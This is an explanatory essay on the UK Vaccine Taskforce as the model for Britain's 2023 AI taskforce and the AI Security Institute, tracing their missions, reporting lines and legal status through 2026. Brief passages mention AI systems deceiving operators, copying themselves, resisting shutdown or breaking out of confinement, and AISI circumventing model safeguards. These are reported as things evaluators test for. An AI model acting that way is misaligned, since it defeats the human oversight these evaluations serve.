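# The Vaccine Taskforce precedent and the design of Britain's 2023 AI taskforce

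## The Vaccine Taskforce, the 2023 AI taskforce and the AI Security Institute

The Vaccine Taskforce (VTF) was the British government unit that secured COVID-19 vaccines for the country between spring 2020 and autumn 2022. In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce for artificial intelligence and presented the VTF as its model. The AI taskforce was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November 2023 it became a standing body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept the same initials.

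In British government, a taskforce is a team that ministers set up for one job, usually for a limited time, with people from several ministries and often from outside government. The Vaccine Taskforce became a model because of its results. By mid-November 2020 it had signed outline agreements with seven vaccine developers, and on 8 December 2020 a patient in Britain became the first person in the world to receive a regulator-approved COVID-19 vaccine outside a clinical trial, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (last updated August 2023).

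The AI unit's names include two technical terms. A foundation model is an AI system trained on huge volumes of text, images or other data so that it can do many different tasks; the large language models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Dates, 2020 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 April 2020 | The VTF sets out its aims in a paper for the government's scientific advisers |
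| 17 April 2020 | The Business Secretary announces the VTF |
| May 2020 | The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, appoints Kate Bingham as its first chair |
| September 2022 | The VTF closes |
| 24 April 2023 | The government announces £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 18 June 2023 | The government names Ian Hogarth as chair |
| 7 September 2023 | The unit becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
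| 2 November 2023 | The unit becomes the AI Safety Institute |
| 14 February 2025 | The institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 22 July 2026 | The government breaks up the institute's parent ministry and moves responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office |

The VTF was at work before the government announced it. A paper by the Vaccine Taskforce (2020) on its own role is dated 6 April, and SAGE, the group of scientists that advised ministers during the emergency, considered it ten days later. Alok Sharma, the Business Secretary, then announced the unit at the daily Downing Street press briefing. The VTF belonged to his ministry, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), whose *Government launches vaccine taskforce to combat coronavirus* (2020) noted that the announcement led many of the weekend newspapers. On the day of the announcement, Horti's *Government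 launches vaccine taskforce* (2020) reported that the team was already running under Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Jonathan Van-Tam, the deputy chief medical officer. The members it listed included the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds medical research, and the drug company AstraZeneca.

After Bingham arrived, a steering group of outside experts and senior civil servants oversaw the VTF's four directorates, which covered strategy, international work, commercial negotiation and programme delivery. In August 2021 the VTF became a joint unit of BEIS and the health ministry. When it closed, its work on vaccine supply went to the UK Health Security Agency as a permanent function, and its work on building up British vaccine manufacturing went to the Office for Life Sciences. Some accounts date its start to May 2020 rather than April, and its end falls in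 September or October 2022, depending on whether one counts the closure or the transfer of the supply work.

Six months after that transfer, on 24 April 2023, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the AI unit, which the government had already mentioned in a March update of its foreign and security strategy. The unit belonged to Donelan's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created that February. Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on progress in AI, became chair in June. The unit's name changed eleven weeks into his work. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained the change by the scale of the risks that the most capable systems might bring.

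Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, and it opened a week later, on the closing day of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government said this put the taskforce on "a permanent footing". Hogarth stayed as chair. Under the plan in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and its evaluations, which are systematic tests of what an AI system can do and how safely it behaves. DSIT kept the policy work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. DSIT also conceded that the meaning of "frontier AI" was disputed, and it let the institute examine narrower, specialised systems with high potential for harm.

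Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary in the Labour government, announced the next change of name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. He promised in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work would not change.

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that this scattered technology policy across government. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other ministries, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Burnham moved the core of the Cabinet Office and the staff of Downing Street into a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC).

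OPMC also contains a new AI Taskforce, which is separate from both AISI and the 2023 taskforce despite its similar name. The 2026 AI Taskforce deals with the government's AI strategy and the use of AI in the economy and public services. Its chair, Lord (Patrick) Vallance, helped to lead the VTF in its first weeks. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

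AISI's website took longer to reflect the reorganisation. On 30 November 2026 its footer still placed the institute within DSIT, beneath *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

### How an ordinary ministry works

A taskforce is meant to move faster than a ministry, which is slowed partly by its accountability to Parliament. A British ministry, or department, is headed by a minister, usually called the Secretary of State, who sits in Parliament and answers there for what the department does. Ministers face questions and debates in the chamber, and scrutiny from select committees, which are groups of members of the House of Commons or House of Lords who each examine one area of policy.

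The history of AISI contains two routine examples of ministers explaining the institute to parliamentary committee chairs. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) explained its purpose to Baroness Stowell, chair of the Lords committee on communications and digital matters, on the day it opened. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, ten days after his speech in Munich to explain the institute's new name.

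Ministers decide policy, but a department's accounting officer, normally its most senior official, the permanent secretary, has a personal duty to satisfy Parliament that its spending is lawful, proper and good value. An accounting officer who thinks a proposal fails one of those tests can ask the minister for a written instruction to go ahead, which passes the responsibility to the minister.

The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, controls total government spending. It sets each department's budget and a limit on what the department may commit without asking. The department needs the Treasury's consent to go above that limit, and for novel or contentious spending of any amount. To get consent, officials write a business case explaining why the department needs the spending, which alternatives they considered, what it will cost, how they will buy the goods or services and who will manage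 the work. For a big project they may write an outline version first and a full version later. The process can take many months, which is tolerable for a road but awkward in a pandemic, when a government may have to pay for a vaccine before anyone knows whether it works.

Departments must choose civil servants on merit after an open competition, which means an advertised post, a screening of applications and a panel interview. They pay by grade, on scales that leave managers little room to match an offer from a private company. Taskforces tend to rely on the exceptions, which are chiefly for short appointments and for people on loan from other employers.

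One way to shorten all this is delegated authority, which lets a unit commit money or make decisions without going back each time to the Treasury or senior ministers. Another is to put the people who must agree into one room, as the VTF did. According to the UK government's review, the unit's formal accountability ran through the usual Civil Service procedures, and permanent secretaries and accounting officers still gave ministers the usual assurances. The key spending decisions, however, went to a single panel of four ministers, from the health ministry, BEIS, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The VTF still had to agree a business case with the Treasury, which it did in July 2020, about three months after it started work.

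The 2023 AI taskforce also kept the ordinary framework, at least on paper. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government", and a background note to the report set out the rules that applied to it. DSIT's permanent secretary was its accounting officer, and DSIT's ministers answered for it to Parliament. The Treasury controlled its spending in the same way as the rest of the department's. Its appointees were subject to DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest and, after they left, to the standard restrictions on jobs for former officials.

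### The 2023 claim to follow the Vaccine Taskforce

The government compared the AI taskforce to the Vaccine Taskforce in two press releases, and the wording changed between them. The first, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* of 24 April 2023, described the new unit as "modelled on the success of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce". It promised a team from government and industry, an expert chair and a direct line to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. It emphasised getting safe AI into use across the economy and giving Britain capabilities of its own. Until a chair was in place, Matt Clifford, chair of the government's research funding agency ARIA, would advise the two politicians on how to build the unit.

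The second release, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* of 18 June, went further, stating that the taskforce would operate "with the same agility and delegated authority" as the VTF so that Hogarth and his team could take decisions quickly. It also reported that AI companies had committed to give the unit early or priority access to their models for research and safety work.

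The June wording changes general praise for the VTF into a claim about powers. The government did not explain in either release which of the VTF's arrangements it meant to reproduce, and the June text does not specify how much Hogarth could spend on his own authority or which decisions he could take. The taskforce's first progress report, in September, does not mention the VTF. Hogarth instead used an older example, praising the "General Groves" energy of his new director, Ollie Ilott, a reference to the American army officer who ran the project to build the atomic bomb. Ilott had led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in its first year, and he came to the taskforce from the Prime Minister's private office.

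Since ministers never itemised the precedent, the comparison has to start from the way the VTF worked. Six of its features have a counterpart, or a claimed one, in the AI unit:

- The mission, meaning what ministers asked the unit to do and how long they expected it to exist.
- The line to the Prime Minister. Johnson chose the VTF's first chair and set her objectives in a letter. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and to the Technology Secretary.
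- A chair from outside government, who in both cases came from venture capital.
- The money, and the authority to commit it.
- The hiring of specialists. The VTF drew its staff from the Civil Service, private companies and universities, and the AI taskforce wanted researchers whom the leading AI companies also wanted.
- The bargaining position with companies. The VTF could offer vaccine developers large orders and help with clinical trials, while the AI taskforce started from a promise of access to models.

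## The mission and how long it was meant to last

Boris Johnson gave the VTF its formal mission in June 2020, about two months after the unit started work. In Kate Bingham's appointment letter he asked her to make sure that the whole population, or whichever groups needed it, could get a vaccine as soon as practicable. He also asked her to see that enough vaccine reached other countries to end the pandemic quickly, and to help plan a vaccine industry that would leave Britain ready for the next one. The government combined these requests into three objectives:

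- to secure promising vaccines for the British population as quickly as possible
- to provide for the distribution of vaccines to other countries
- to strengthen Britain's own capacity to develop, manufacture and supply vaccines.

*Learnings from the vaccines taskforce* (Carroll, Nguyen Van Tam and colleagues, 2024) credits much of the VTF's performance to its leaders writing the mission down early. In the unit's second month, after Johnson had appointed Bingham, they agreed a paper with him that fixed the mission and objectives. Staff could then make decisions themselves because they knew exactly what the unit was for. Three of the five co-authors worked in the VTF: Stuart Carroll as a policy adviser, Jonathan Van-Tam as its clinical adviser and Ruth Todd as programme director. The article is a commentary on their own experience, so it is good evidence of how the VTF worked internally but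 weaker evidence of why it did well.

Progress and disappointments on the objective for the British population were easy to check because they could be measured in doses and dates. The VTF secured 100 million doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine on 17 May 2020. The regulator approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, six days before the first patient received it. By September 2022, according to the UK government's review, people in Britain had received more than 150 million doses. But the government cancelled its order with Valneva, cut its order with Sanofi and GSK from 60 million doses to 7.5 million, and gave away its Janssen doses without using any at home.

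The original orders from all seven developers came to more than 350 million doses, over five for every person in the country, and some critics accused Britain of stockpiling at the expense of poorer countries. Carroll and colleagues deny this, saying the VTF over-ordered as insurance because nobody knew which vaccines would work. The VTF estimated in its business case that any one candidate had a 5 to 10 per cent chance of success.

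The international objective also had numerical targets, and the results fell short of them. At the G7 summit in June 2021, Johnson promised to donate 100 million surplus doses. A year later Britain had delivered 84.4 million, to 42 countries, and the government blamed falling demand for the gap. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to have 2 billion doses available by the end of 2021 and had delivered about 1.7 billion by September 2022. Britain gave COVAX £548 million but was one of many funders, so the COVAX shortfall is weak evidence about the VTF's own performance.

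The objective on domestic capacity is harder to measure with numbers. The VTF invested more than £405 million in British manufacturing, including two sites used during the emergency. Oxford Biomedica produced the active substance for over 76 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, and a Wockhardt plant in north Wales put over 87 million doses into vials. But Britain's readiness for a future pandemic can't be confirmed until one happens. The government's review covered this objective only as it related to the COVID-19 response, and left the rest to a separate evaluation.

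Even the objective for the British population became less exact. It originally included the words "as quickly as possible". By the time the VTF closed, ministers had replaced them with the aim of achieving lasting immunity, because adults by then needed booster doses, and the review assessed the VTF against the later version. That aim was harder to measure than speed, because a programme that has to keep offering boosters has no obvious date on which it has achieved lasting immunity.

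### Three aims for the AI taskforce

The government also gave the AI taskforce three aims in April 2023, but they were much less definite. The first was sovereign capability, which meant roughly that Britain should have its own AI infrastructure and expertise and be a world leader in foundation models. The second was to use foundation models in public services, where the government expected them to speed up medical diagnosis and free up teachers' time. The third was to make the models safe and reliable.

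At this stage safety was mainly a route to the other two aims. Michelle Donelan said the public and business needed to trust AI systems before they would adopt them, and she called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop. The money was meant for foundation model infrastructure and buying AI for public services.

Only the public-service aim had a deadline of its own. The government expected the first pilots to start within six months, by 24 October 2023. It did not say how much capability would count as sovereign, or what the taskforce would have to show before anyone could call the models safe. A minister could have reported the VTF's progress in doses, but there was no agreed unit for measuring the AI taskforce's progress.

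Outsiders had room to propose missions for the taskforce, and in July the most detailed proposal came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He wrote in a personal capacity while on paternity leave, though Anthropic was one of the companies the taskforce would be testing. His *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* argued that the unit should concentrate on evaluating frontier models. It ranked possible tasks from P0, without which "you're not going to do anything useful", to P3, which would be nice to have.

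The P0 task was to be able to put questions to any leading model and study the answers. Clark thought the taskforce could do about 90 per cent of the work through an API, which lets outside software send prompts to a company's model. It would need the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only where no API existed, for instance when a model had leaked. With this access, officials could check companies' claims for themselves and test models before release. Clark imagined the government telling a company that it could release a model only if British experts had examined it for a particular kind of misuse.

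He ranked developing tests for two kinds of risk as P1. One was misuse, where government had an advantage because it could compare a model's answers with classified information. The other was misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, he suggested asking a model how its developers had confined it and what it would take to break out, then looking for signs that it was hiding what it knew. He admitted that this might sound like science fiction. He also warned that evaluation was much harder than most politicians realized, and thought a serious attempt would be useful if only to show them how hard it was.

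Clark ranked several other things lower. Universities and research groups could study bias and other effects on society just as well as the taskforce. A regular report on the state of the field might take up time and change little. Good testing would lead to ideas for regulation, but proposing them was likely to make enemies in Whitehall. Grants came last because it was easy to spend money on them and feel effective.

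Clark hardly addressed two of the government's three aims in his essay. He advised the taskforce against acquiring the skills to train its own models, as he considered training far more expensive and much less well understood than testing, and he did not include pilots in public services. The staff he listed total 15 to 20 people.

Hogarth's first progress report, two months later, was close to Clark's view of the job. The Frontier AI Taskforce described its mission as building a research team able to evaluate risk at the frontier of AI, and Hogarth attributed that mission to the Prime Minister. He argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be marking their own homework. Little remained of the other two aims, though he had put Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, on the advisory board to speak about uses of AI in front-line services.

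There is no evidence that Clark's essay caused the change. A simpler explanation is the AI Safety Summit, which Britain was to host on 1 and 2 November. The report mentions the summit repeatedly, including in its appeal for recruits and its plans with partner organisations. For those few weeks the taskforce, like the VTF, had a date by which it had to produce something. But the progress Hogarth could report in September consisted of the researchers, advisers, partners and promises of access to models he had assembled. These were inputs, comparable to the VTF's staff rather than the vaccine doses it was set up to deliver.

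### From taskforce to institute

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on the second day of the summit, nine days after the six months for the public-service pilots ended. DSIT gave the institute a new mission, to "minimise surprise" for Britain and the rest of the world from sudden, unforeseen advances in AI. It was to do this by testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public.

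DSIT expected the early tests to cover four areas:

- misuse, such as help with cybercrime or with chemical and biological weapons
- effects on society, including biased output, discrimination, manipulation and harm to democracy
- the strength of the safeguards that companies build into their systems
- loss of control, where a system might deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to stop it.

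Under the plan, AISI would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would have no responsibility for decisions about release. This gave it much less power than Clark's idea that a company might need the approval of British experts before it launched a model.

The institute kept the taskforce's research team and advisory board. DSIT used other programmes to pursue the two aims the institute dropped. In January 2025 the government responded to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* by promising to increase publicly controlled computing power for AI at least twentyfold by 2030. By the following month DSIT had a Sovereign AI unit, which negotiated an agreement with Anthropic on the use of AI in public services. In April 2026 the government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund to invest in British firms. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported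 that after Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, control of the fund was split between the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST).

| Aim in April 2023 | After November 2023 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign capability | DSIT, later with a Sovereign AI unit | Sovereign AI Fund, under DBIST and the Cabinet Office |
| Use in public services | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
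| Safety research | AISI, within DSIT | AISI, under the Cabinet Office |

The Cabinet Office says it took over responsibility for AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI in July 2026, which partly reunites the three aims. Separate teams still pursue them, and the 2026 AI Taskforce, which handles strategy, has inherited more of the April 2023 programme than AISI has.

Narrowing the mission made sense, because one small team would have struggled to buy software for hospitals, foster a national industry and test the world's most advanced models all at once. But it is still hard to check whether AISI is achieving the narrower mission. If it does its job well, ministers hear about a danger in time, often in private, and nobody can count the surprises this prevents. Observers can count AISI's activity, including the vulnerabilities it finds, but they can't know how many it should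 have found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge AISI highly effective. They point out that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, that safety organisations around the world use its testing tools, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

### From safety to security

When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, the UK government announced two changes to its remit. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle said its work would not change, and Ian Hogarth said it had concentrated on security from the start.

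A good deal of evidence supports Hogarth. His advisory board in 2023 included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. DSIT's plan for the institute listed weapons and cybercrime first among its tests, and Donelan told Baroness Stowell that safety and security were both in scope.

In the 2023 plan, "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from attack or theft. By the time of Kyle's speech, "security" meant protecting the country from people who might use AI to do harm, which would mostly have come under safety in the 2023 plan.

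The claim of continuity is weakest on bias. The 2023 plan included tests for biased output and systemic discrimination, and mentioned techniques for finding bias in training data. Kyle told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that other DSIT programmes would handle these matters, among them the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. The institute therefore lost part of the work set out in the published plan, but its tests for weapons, cyber-attacks and weak safeguards continued as before. Clark would probably have minded the change less than most, having argued in 2023 that the taskforce had no special advantage in work on social effects.

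Kyle also told Onwurah, though he had not said so in the press release, that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, open or closed. He warned that future dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misused them. Loss of control therefore stayed on the agenda under the new name. Eight months later, in *AI Security Institute*, the government minister Lloyd (2025) still listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects, beside cyber, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse.

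AI Now, an American research institute critical of the large AI companies, saw the change differently. It took AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. It objected that the models were themselves a security risk because they were vulnerable to cyber-attack. Kyle, however, described the partnership's purpose as assessing what advanced AI could do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. The renaming is evidence that the government wanted to study how an enemy might use a model, but only a hint that it wanted to give models to the armed forces.

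In November 2026, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham added to AISI's work by asking it to publish proposals for new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami and offering its expertise to other countries. This revives DSIT's 2023 hope that the institute's evidence would lay the foundations for international rules on AI. It is also AISI's closest equivalent to the VTF's objective on international distribution, though international standards need broader agreement between countries than vaccine shipments do.

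### When a taskforce should end

The VTF lasted nearly two and a half years. The government's review divides its life into three phases: the race to secure a first vaccine, protection through boosters and against new variants, and a gradual shift to ordinary arrangements. In the last phase the VTF was buying vaccines for future years, and the Treasury had already set vaccine budgets up to 2025, beyond the VTF's closure. The UK Health Security Agency and the Office for Life Sciences carried on its work after it closed.

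Carroll and colleagues think the government should have planned for this from the beginning. They argue that a taskforce exists to solve a specific problem and perhaps ought to be called a "task and finish force". An explicit end, or an explicit plan for the unit to turn into something else, would have helped the VTF prepare successors and pass its methods on to the permanent health bodies. They think this is especially important for a unit that relies on outside experts, who will go back to their own careers. They also warn against "taskforcification", the belief that a taskforce is always the right structure. In their view, the mission should determine the structure.

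On their account, the taskforce model suits a new problem that cuts across ministries and that no department already handles. It works under great uncertainty, and it needs a few specific goals and a limited time to reach them. Frontier AI in 2023 met most of these conditions. It concerned the security agencies, the health service and the economy, and no part of government had a team for testing AI models.

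The mission also looked urgent. According to UK Parliament records, Donelan told a committee of MPs that the next generation of models would arrive within six months, while a new law took about a year. She accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate. Setting up a unit by ministerial decision let the government act in the meantime.

The VTF had done its main job once a vaccine had passed its trials and enough people had received it. Testing AI models has no such end point, because a company will soon replace its model with a more capable one and the testers have to start again. DSIT gave much the same reason for making the taskforce permanent in November 2023, saying that the need for it had only become more pressing.

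The contrast with vaccines is easy to overstate, though, because supplying them also became permanent work as the virus kept changing and the population went on needing boosters. In both cases the work outlasted the emergency, and the government had to decide where it should go once the emergency unit had done the hard part of starting it.

Seen this way, the 2023 AI taskforce did have a task it could finish, which was to get a competent testing team into government before the summit. It did so, and handed the team to a permanent body after just over six months. Nobody described the task that way in April 2023, when ministers gave the taskforce no end date and expected much more from it. But the result is fairly close to what Carroll and colleagues recommended the following year, a short burst of unusual effort followed by a planned successor. The 2026 AI Taskforce fits their definition less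 well because its job, the government's overall strategy for AI, is neither specific nor likely to be over soon.

DSIT offered to continue the new institute's funding at the same yearly level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that ministers announced an additional £120 million in October 2026.

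### The institute's position in law

A permanent body usually needs more protection than a temporary one, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) has very little. It calls itself a research organisation within its parent ministry. Because it has no separate legal existence and depends on the ministry's powers, ministers can rename, redirect or move it without asking Parliament for a new law. Kyle renamed and redirected it in 2025, and Burnham moved it in 2026. The VTF was in the same position when ministers closed it, which was convenient for a unit with a task to finish because there was no act of Parliament to repeal. This lack of protection is a weakness in an institute that has to recruit researchers and win the confidence of foreign companies over many years. According to Raconteur, Hogarth has warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations.

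The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised to change this. It planned a law on the most powerful AI models. A written ministerial statement to Parliament in January 2025 said the law would place the institute "on a statutory footing", meaning that an act of Parliament would establish it and define its functions. eWeek reported that the bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund and oversee but do not run day to day.

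A statutory footing can make a body more secure, give it powers, or both, and the government's explanation leaned towards the first. According to *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the purpose was to strengthen the institute's role in leading voluntary cooperation with AI developers and coordinating safety work between countries. The same legislation would impose binding duties on the companies, and the government said it would publish a consultation on its proposals shortly.

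Some supporters of AISI wanted it to be independent but did not want it to become a regulator. One was the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former Prime Minister. Its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommended an independent technical body that would develop tests and standards and support outside assessments of companies' safety practices.

Ministers then stopped talking about the plan. Kyle did not mention it in the press release on the new name or in his letter to Onwurah ten days later. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment about the institute.

 

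That October a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions, and Lloyd also pointed to the existing regulators. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026, Narayan described AISI's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions.

In a Lords debate in June 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch.

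In the autumn, parliamentary committees preferred to give the powers to another body. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new AI regulator. In October Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister of state for AI, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI, replied that he had offered no new regulatory power and no timetable.

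The fullest proposal is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would see a model before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act when AISI and a company disagreed about a risk.

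A House of Commons select committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and for a statutory regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would have the power to pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service.

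This arrangement would leave AISI's mission much as DSIT wrote it in 2023. Its practical advantage is that companies may show more to a scientific body that cannot punish them. The drawback is that AISI could still have no model to test unless the new law obliged companies to provide one. On 30 November 2026 Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, but they remained free to decline.

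## Reporting directly to the Prime Minister

AISI has no statutory basis, so its influence depends on which ministers listen to it. The Prime Minister's attention matters most, because the Prime Minister appoints the other ministers and can settle arguments between them. All three taskforces had some claim to that attention, on different terms.

### What a direct line does

When a team inside a ministry wants the Prime Minister to make a decision, an official writes a submission, a short paper that explains the choice and recommends an answer. The team's director approves it, then the director-general, who manages several directors, and the permanent secretary too if the matter is important. Lawyers and finance staff add comments. The paper then goes to the Secretary of State's private office, the small group of civil servants who manage the minister's diary and papers. The Secretary of State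 decides whether it goes further.

If the proposal affects other ministries, the Secretary of State writes to ask their ministers to agree. Each minister takes advice from officials, who may object. The officials then try to negotiate, often with the Cabinet Office as a broker, and a committee of ministers takes up whatever they cannot settle. Most disagreements end along the way. The Prime Minister hears about the rest, sometimes weeks after the team first wrote its paper.

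A chair who reports directly to the Prime Minister can call the Prime Minister's private office on the first day, without going through the director, the director-general, the permanent secretary and the Secretary of State. The Prime Minister can then settle a dispute between ministries. The chair may rarely need to call, because officials in other ministries know it is possible and so have a reason to settle quickly.

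A well-connected chair cannot remove every obstacle. In 2020 the VTF needed a licence before it could legally buy vaccines. Public Health England, which helped to run the country's 17 other vaccination programmes, already had a licence and the qualified staff. It had to help the VTF get its own licence, according to *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending on behalf of Parliament.

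The people a chair bypasses are also useful, because they may notice a mistake in a paper or remember that another team tried the same thing and failed. Parliament also loses some of its ability to scrutinise the work. A select committee can regularly question a Secretary of State about a single ministry's work, while the Prime Minister answers questions in the Commons once a week, on every subject. The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other select committees, questions the Prime Minister at length, but only a few times a year. Andy Burnham had been in office for four months before his first session with the committee.

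A personal connection also ends when either person leaves. AISI has worked under three Prime Ministers since it opened in November 2023, and each had to decide how much to hear from it.

### The Vaccine Taskforce's chair and its formal home

Kate Bingham reported directly to Boris Johnson, but the unit she chaired, the VTF, belonged to BEIS. The National Audit Office found that the chair set the overall direction and strategy and was not accountable to BEIS or the health ministry. The VTF's senior responsible owner, the government's title for the person who answers for a major project, was responsible for its performance and reported to the accounting officer at BEIS. BEIS answered to Parliament for the supply of vaccines.

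The VTF's committees were divided in the same way. Bingham chaired the steering group, which set the strategy and made recommendations. The senior responsible owner chaired the programme board, which was the main decision-making body. The chief scientific adviser chaired a separate expert advisory board. Ministers approved the large contracts. Bingham therefore had no formal power to commit the government to buying anything, but she could go directly to Johnson if the formal process stalled.

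The formal route of accountability was also unfinished for much of 2020. The senior responsible owner took up the post in June, but BEIS did not settle the details of the job until November. By the end of October the department had signed four vaccine contracts. If one had gone badly wrong, an inquiry might have struggled to establish who was answerable.

Government accounts of the VTF emphasise different parts of this arrangement. The official review of the unit described accountability through the usual Civil Service procedures, while *AI to power change at the heart of government*, a UK government press release of July 2026, called the VTF "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister". The press release's description fits the chair's position well but the unit's poorly. The review does not convey how unusual it was for the head of a government programme to be independent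 of the ministry that paid for it.

The VTF settled disputes between ministries through a panel of four ministers as well as through Bingham's direct line to Johnson. By 8 December 2020 the panel had met six times and approved every vaccine contract, so Johnson did not have to arbitrate between his ministers on each purchase. Because a Prime Minister has little time in a pandemic, the panel may have mattered more from week to week than Bingham's access to him.

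The VTF's choice of vaccines determined how other bodies would have to store, transport and administer them, yet no one from the health ministry, Public Health England or NHS England sat on the steering group when BEIS set it up in May 2020. After the VTF was reorganised in June, Public Health England complained that the taskforce's senior boards lacked people with experience of running vaccination programmes, while NHS England told the auditors that the VTF had consulted it regularly. Neither body had regular senior representation until September.

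Meanwhile the health ministry, NHS England and Public Health England had each set up a board to plan the vaccinations. A letter between the accounting officers finally established in August which ministry was responsible for what. In September the Health Secretary put a single official from NHS England in charge of deployment, under a new board that NHS England and BEIS co-chaired. In November the government appointed a minister to oversee deployment. The confusion did not delay the first vaccinations, but it shows that a unit with quick access to the Prime Minister can neglect people it doesn't need to persuade.

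### Two people to report to in 2023

In June 2023 the UK government announced that Ian Hogarth would chair the AI taskforce, "reporting directly to the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary". On paper, he therefore also reported to the head of the ministry that housed his taskforce, whereas Bingham had reported only to the Prime Minister.

This made Hogarth easier to hold to account, because the Technology Secretary could answer in Parliament for the chair as well as for his staff. DSIT also shared responsibility with Hogarth for finding and dealing with his conflicts of interest.

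The drawback of reporting to both Sunak and the Technology Secretary was that they could disagree, and the government's announcement did not explain whose instructions would prevail. There is no sign that they did disagree, and it was unlikely while Sunak was preparing to host the AI Safety Summit. Sunak was Prime Minister throughout the taskforce's short life, but the Technology Secretary changed. Chloe Smith held the post when Hogarth was appointed chair, while Michelle Donelan was on maternity leave, and Donelan returned before the summit.

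Hogarth's director, Ollie Ilott, had also come from Sunak's private office, which Hogarth would call to reach the Prime Minister. Ilott knew how the office worked and who was in it, and this probably helped Hogarth as much as the official wording that he reported directly to the Prime Minister.

In 2023 the government copied the VTF's reporting line to the Prime Minister, but also tied the new taskforce to the ministry. This more cautious design suited a unit that was spending far less and didn't have to sign contracts quickly in competition with many other countries.

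### An institute inside a ministry

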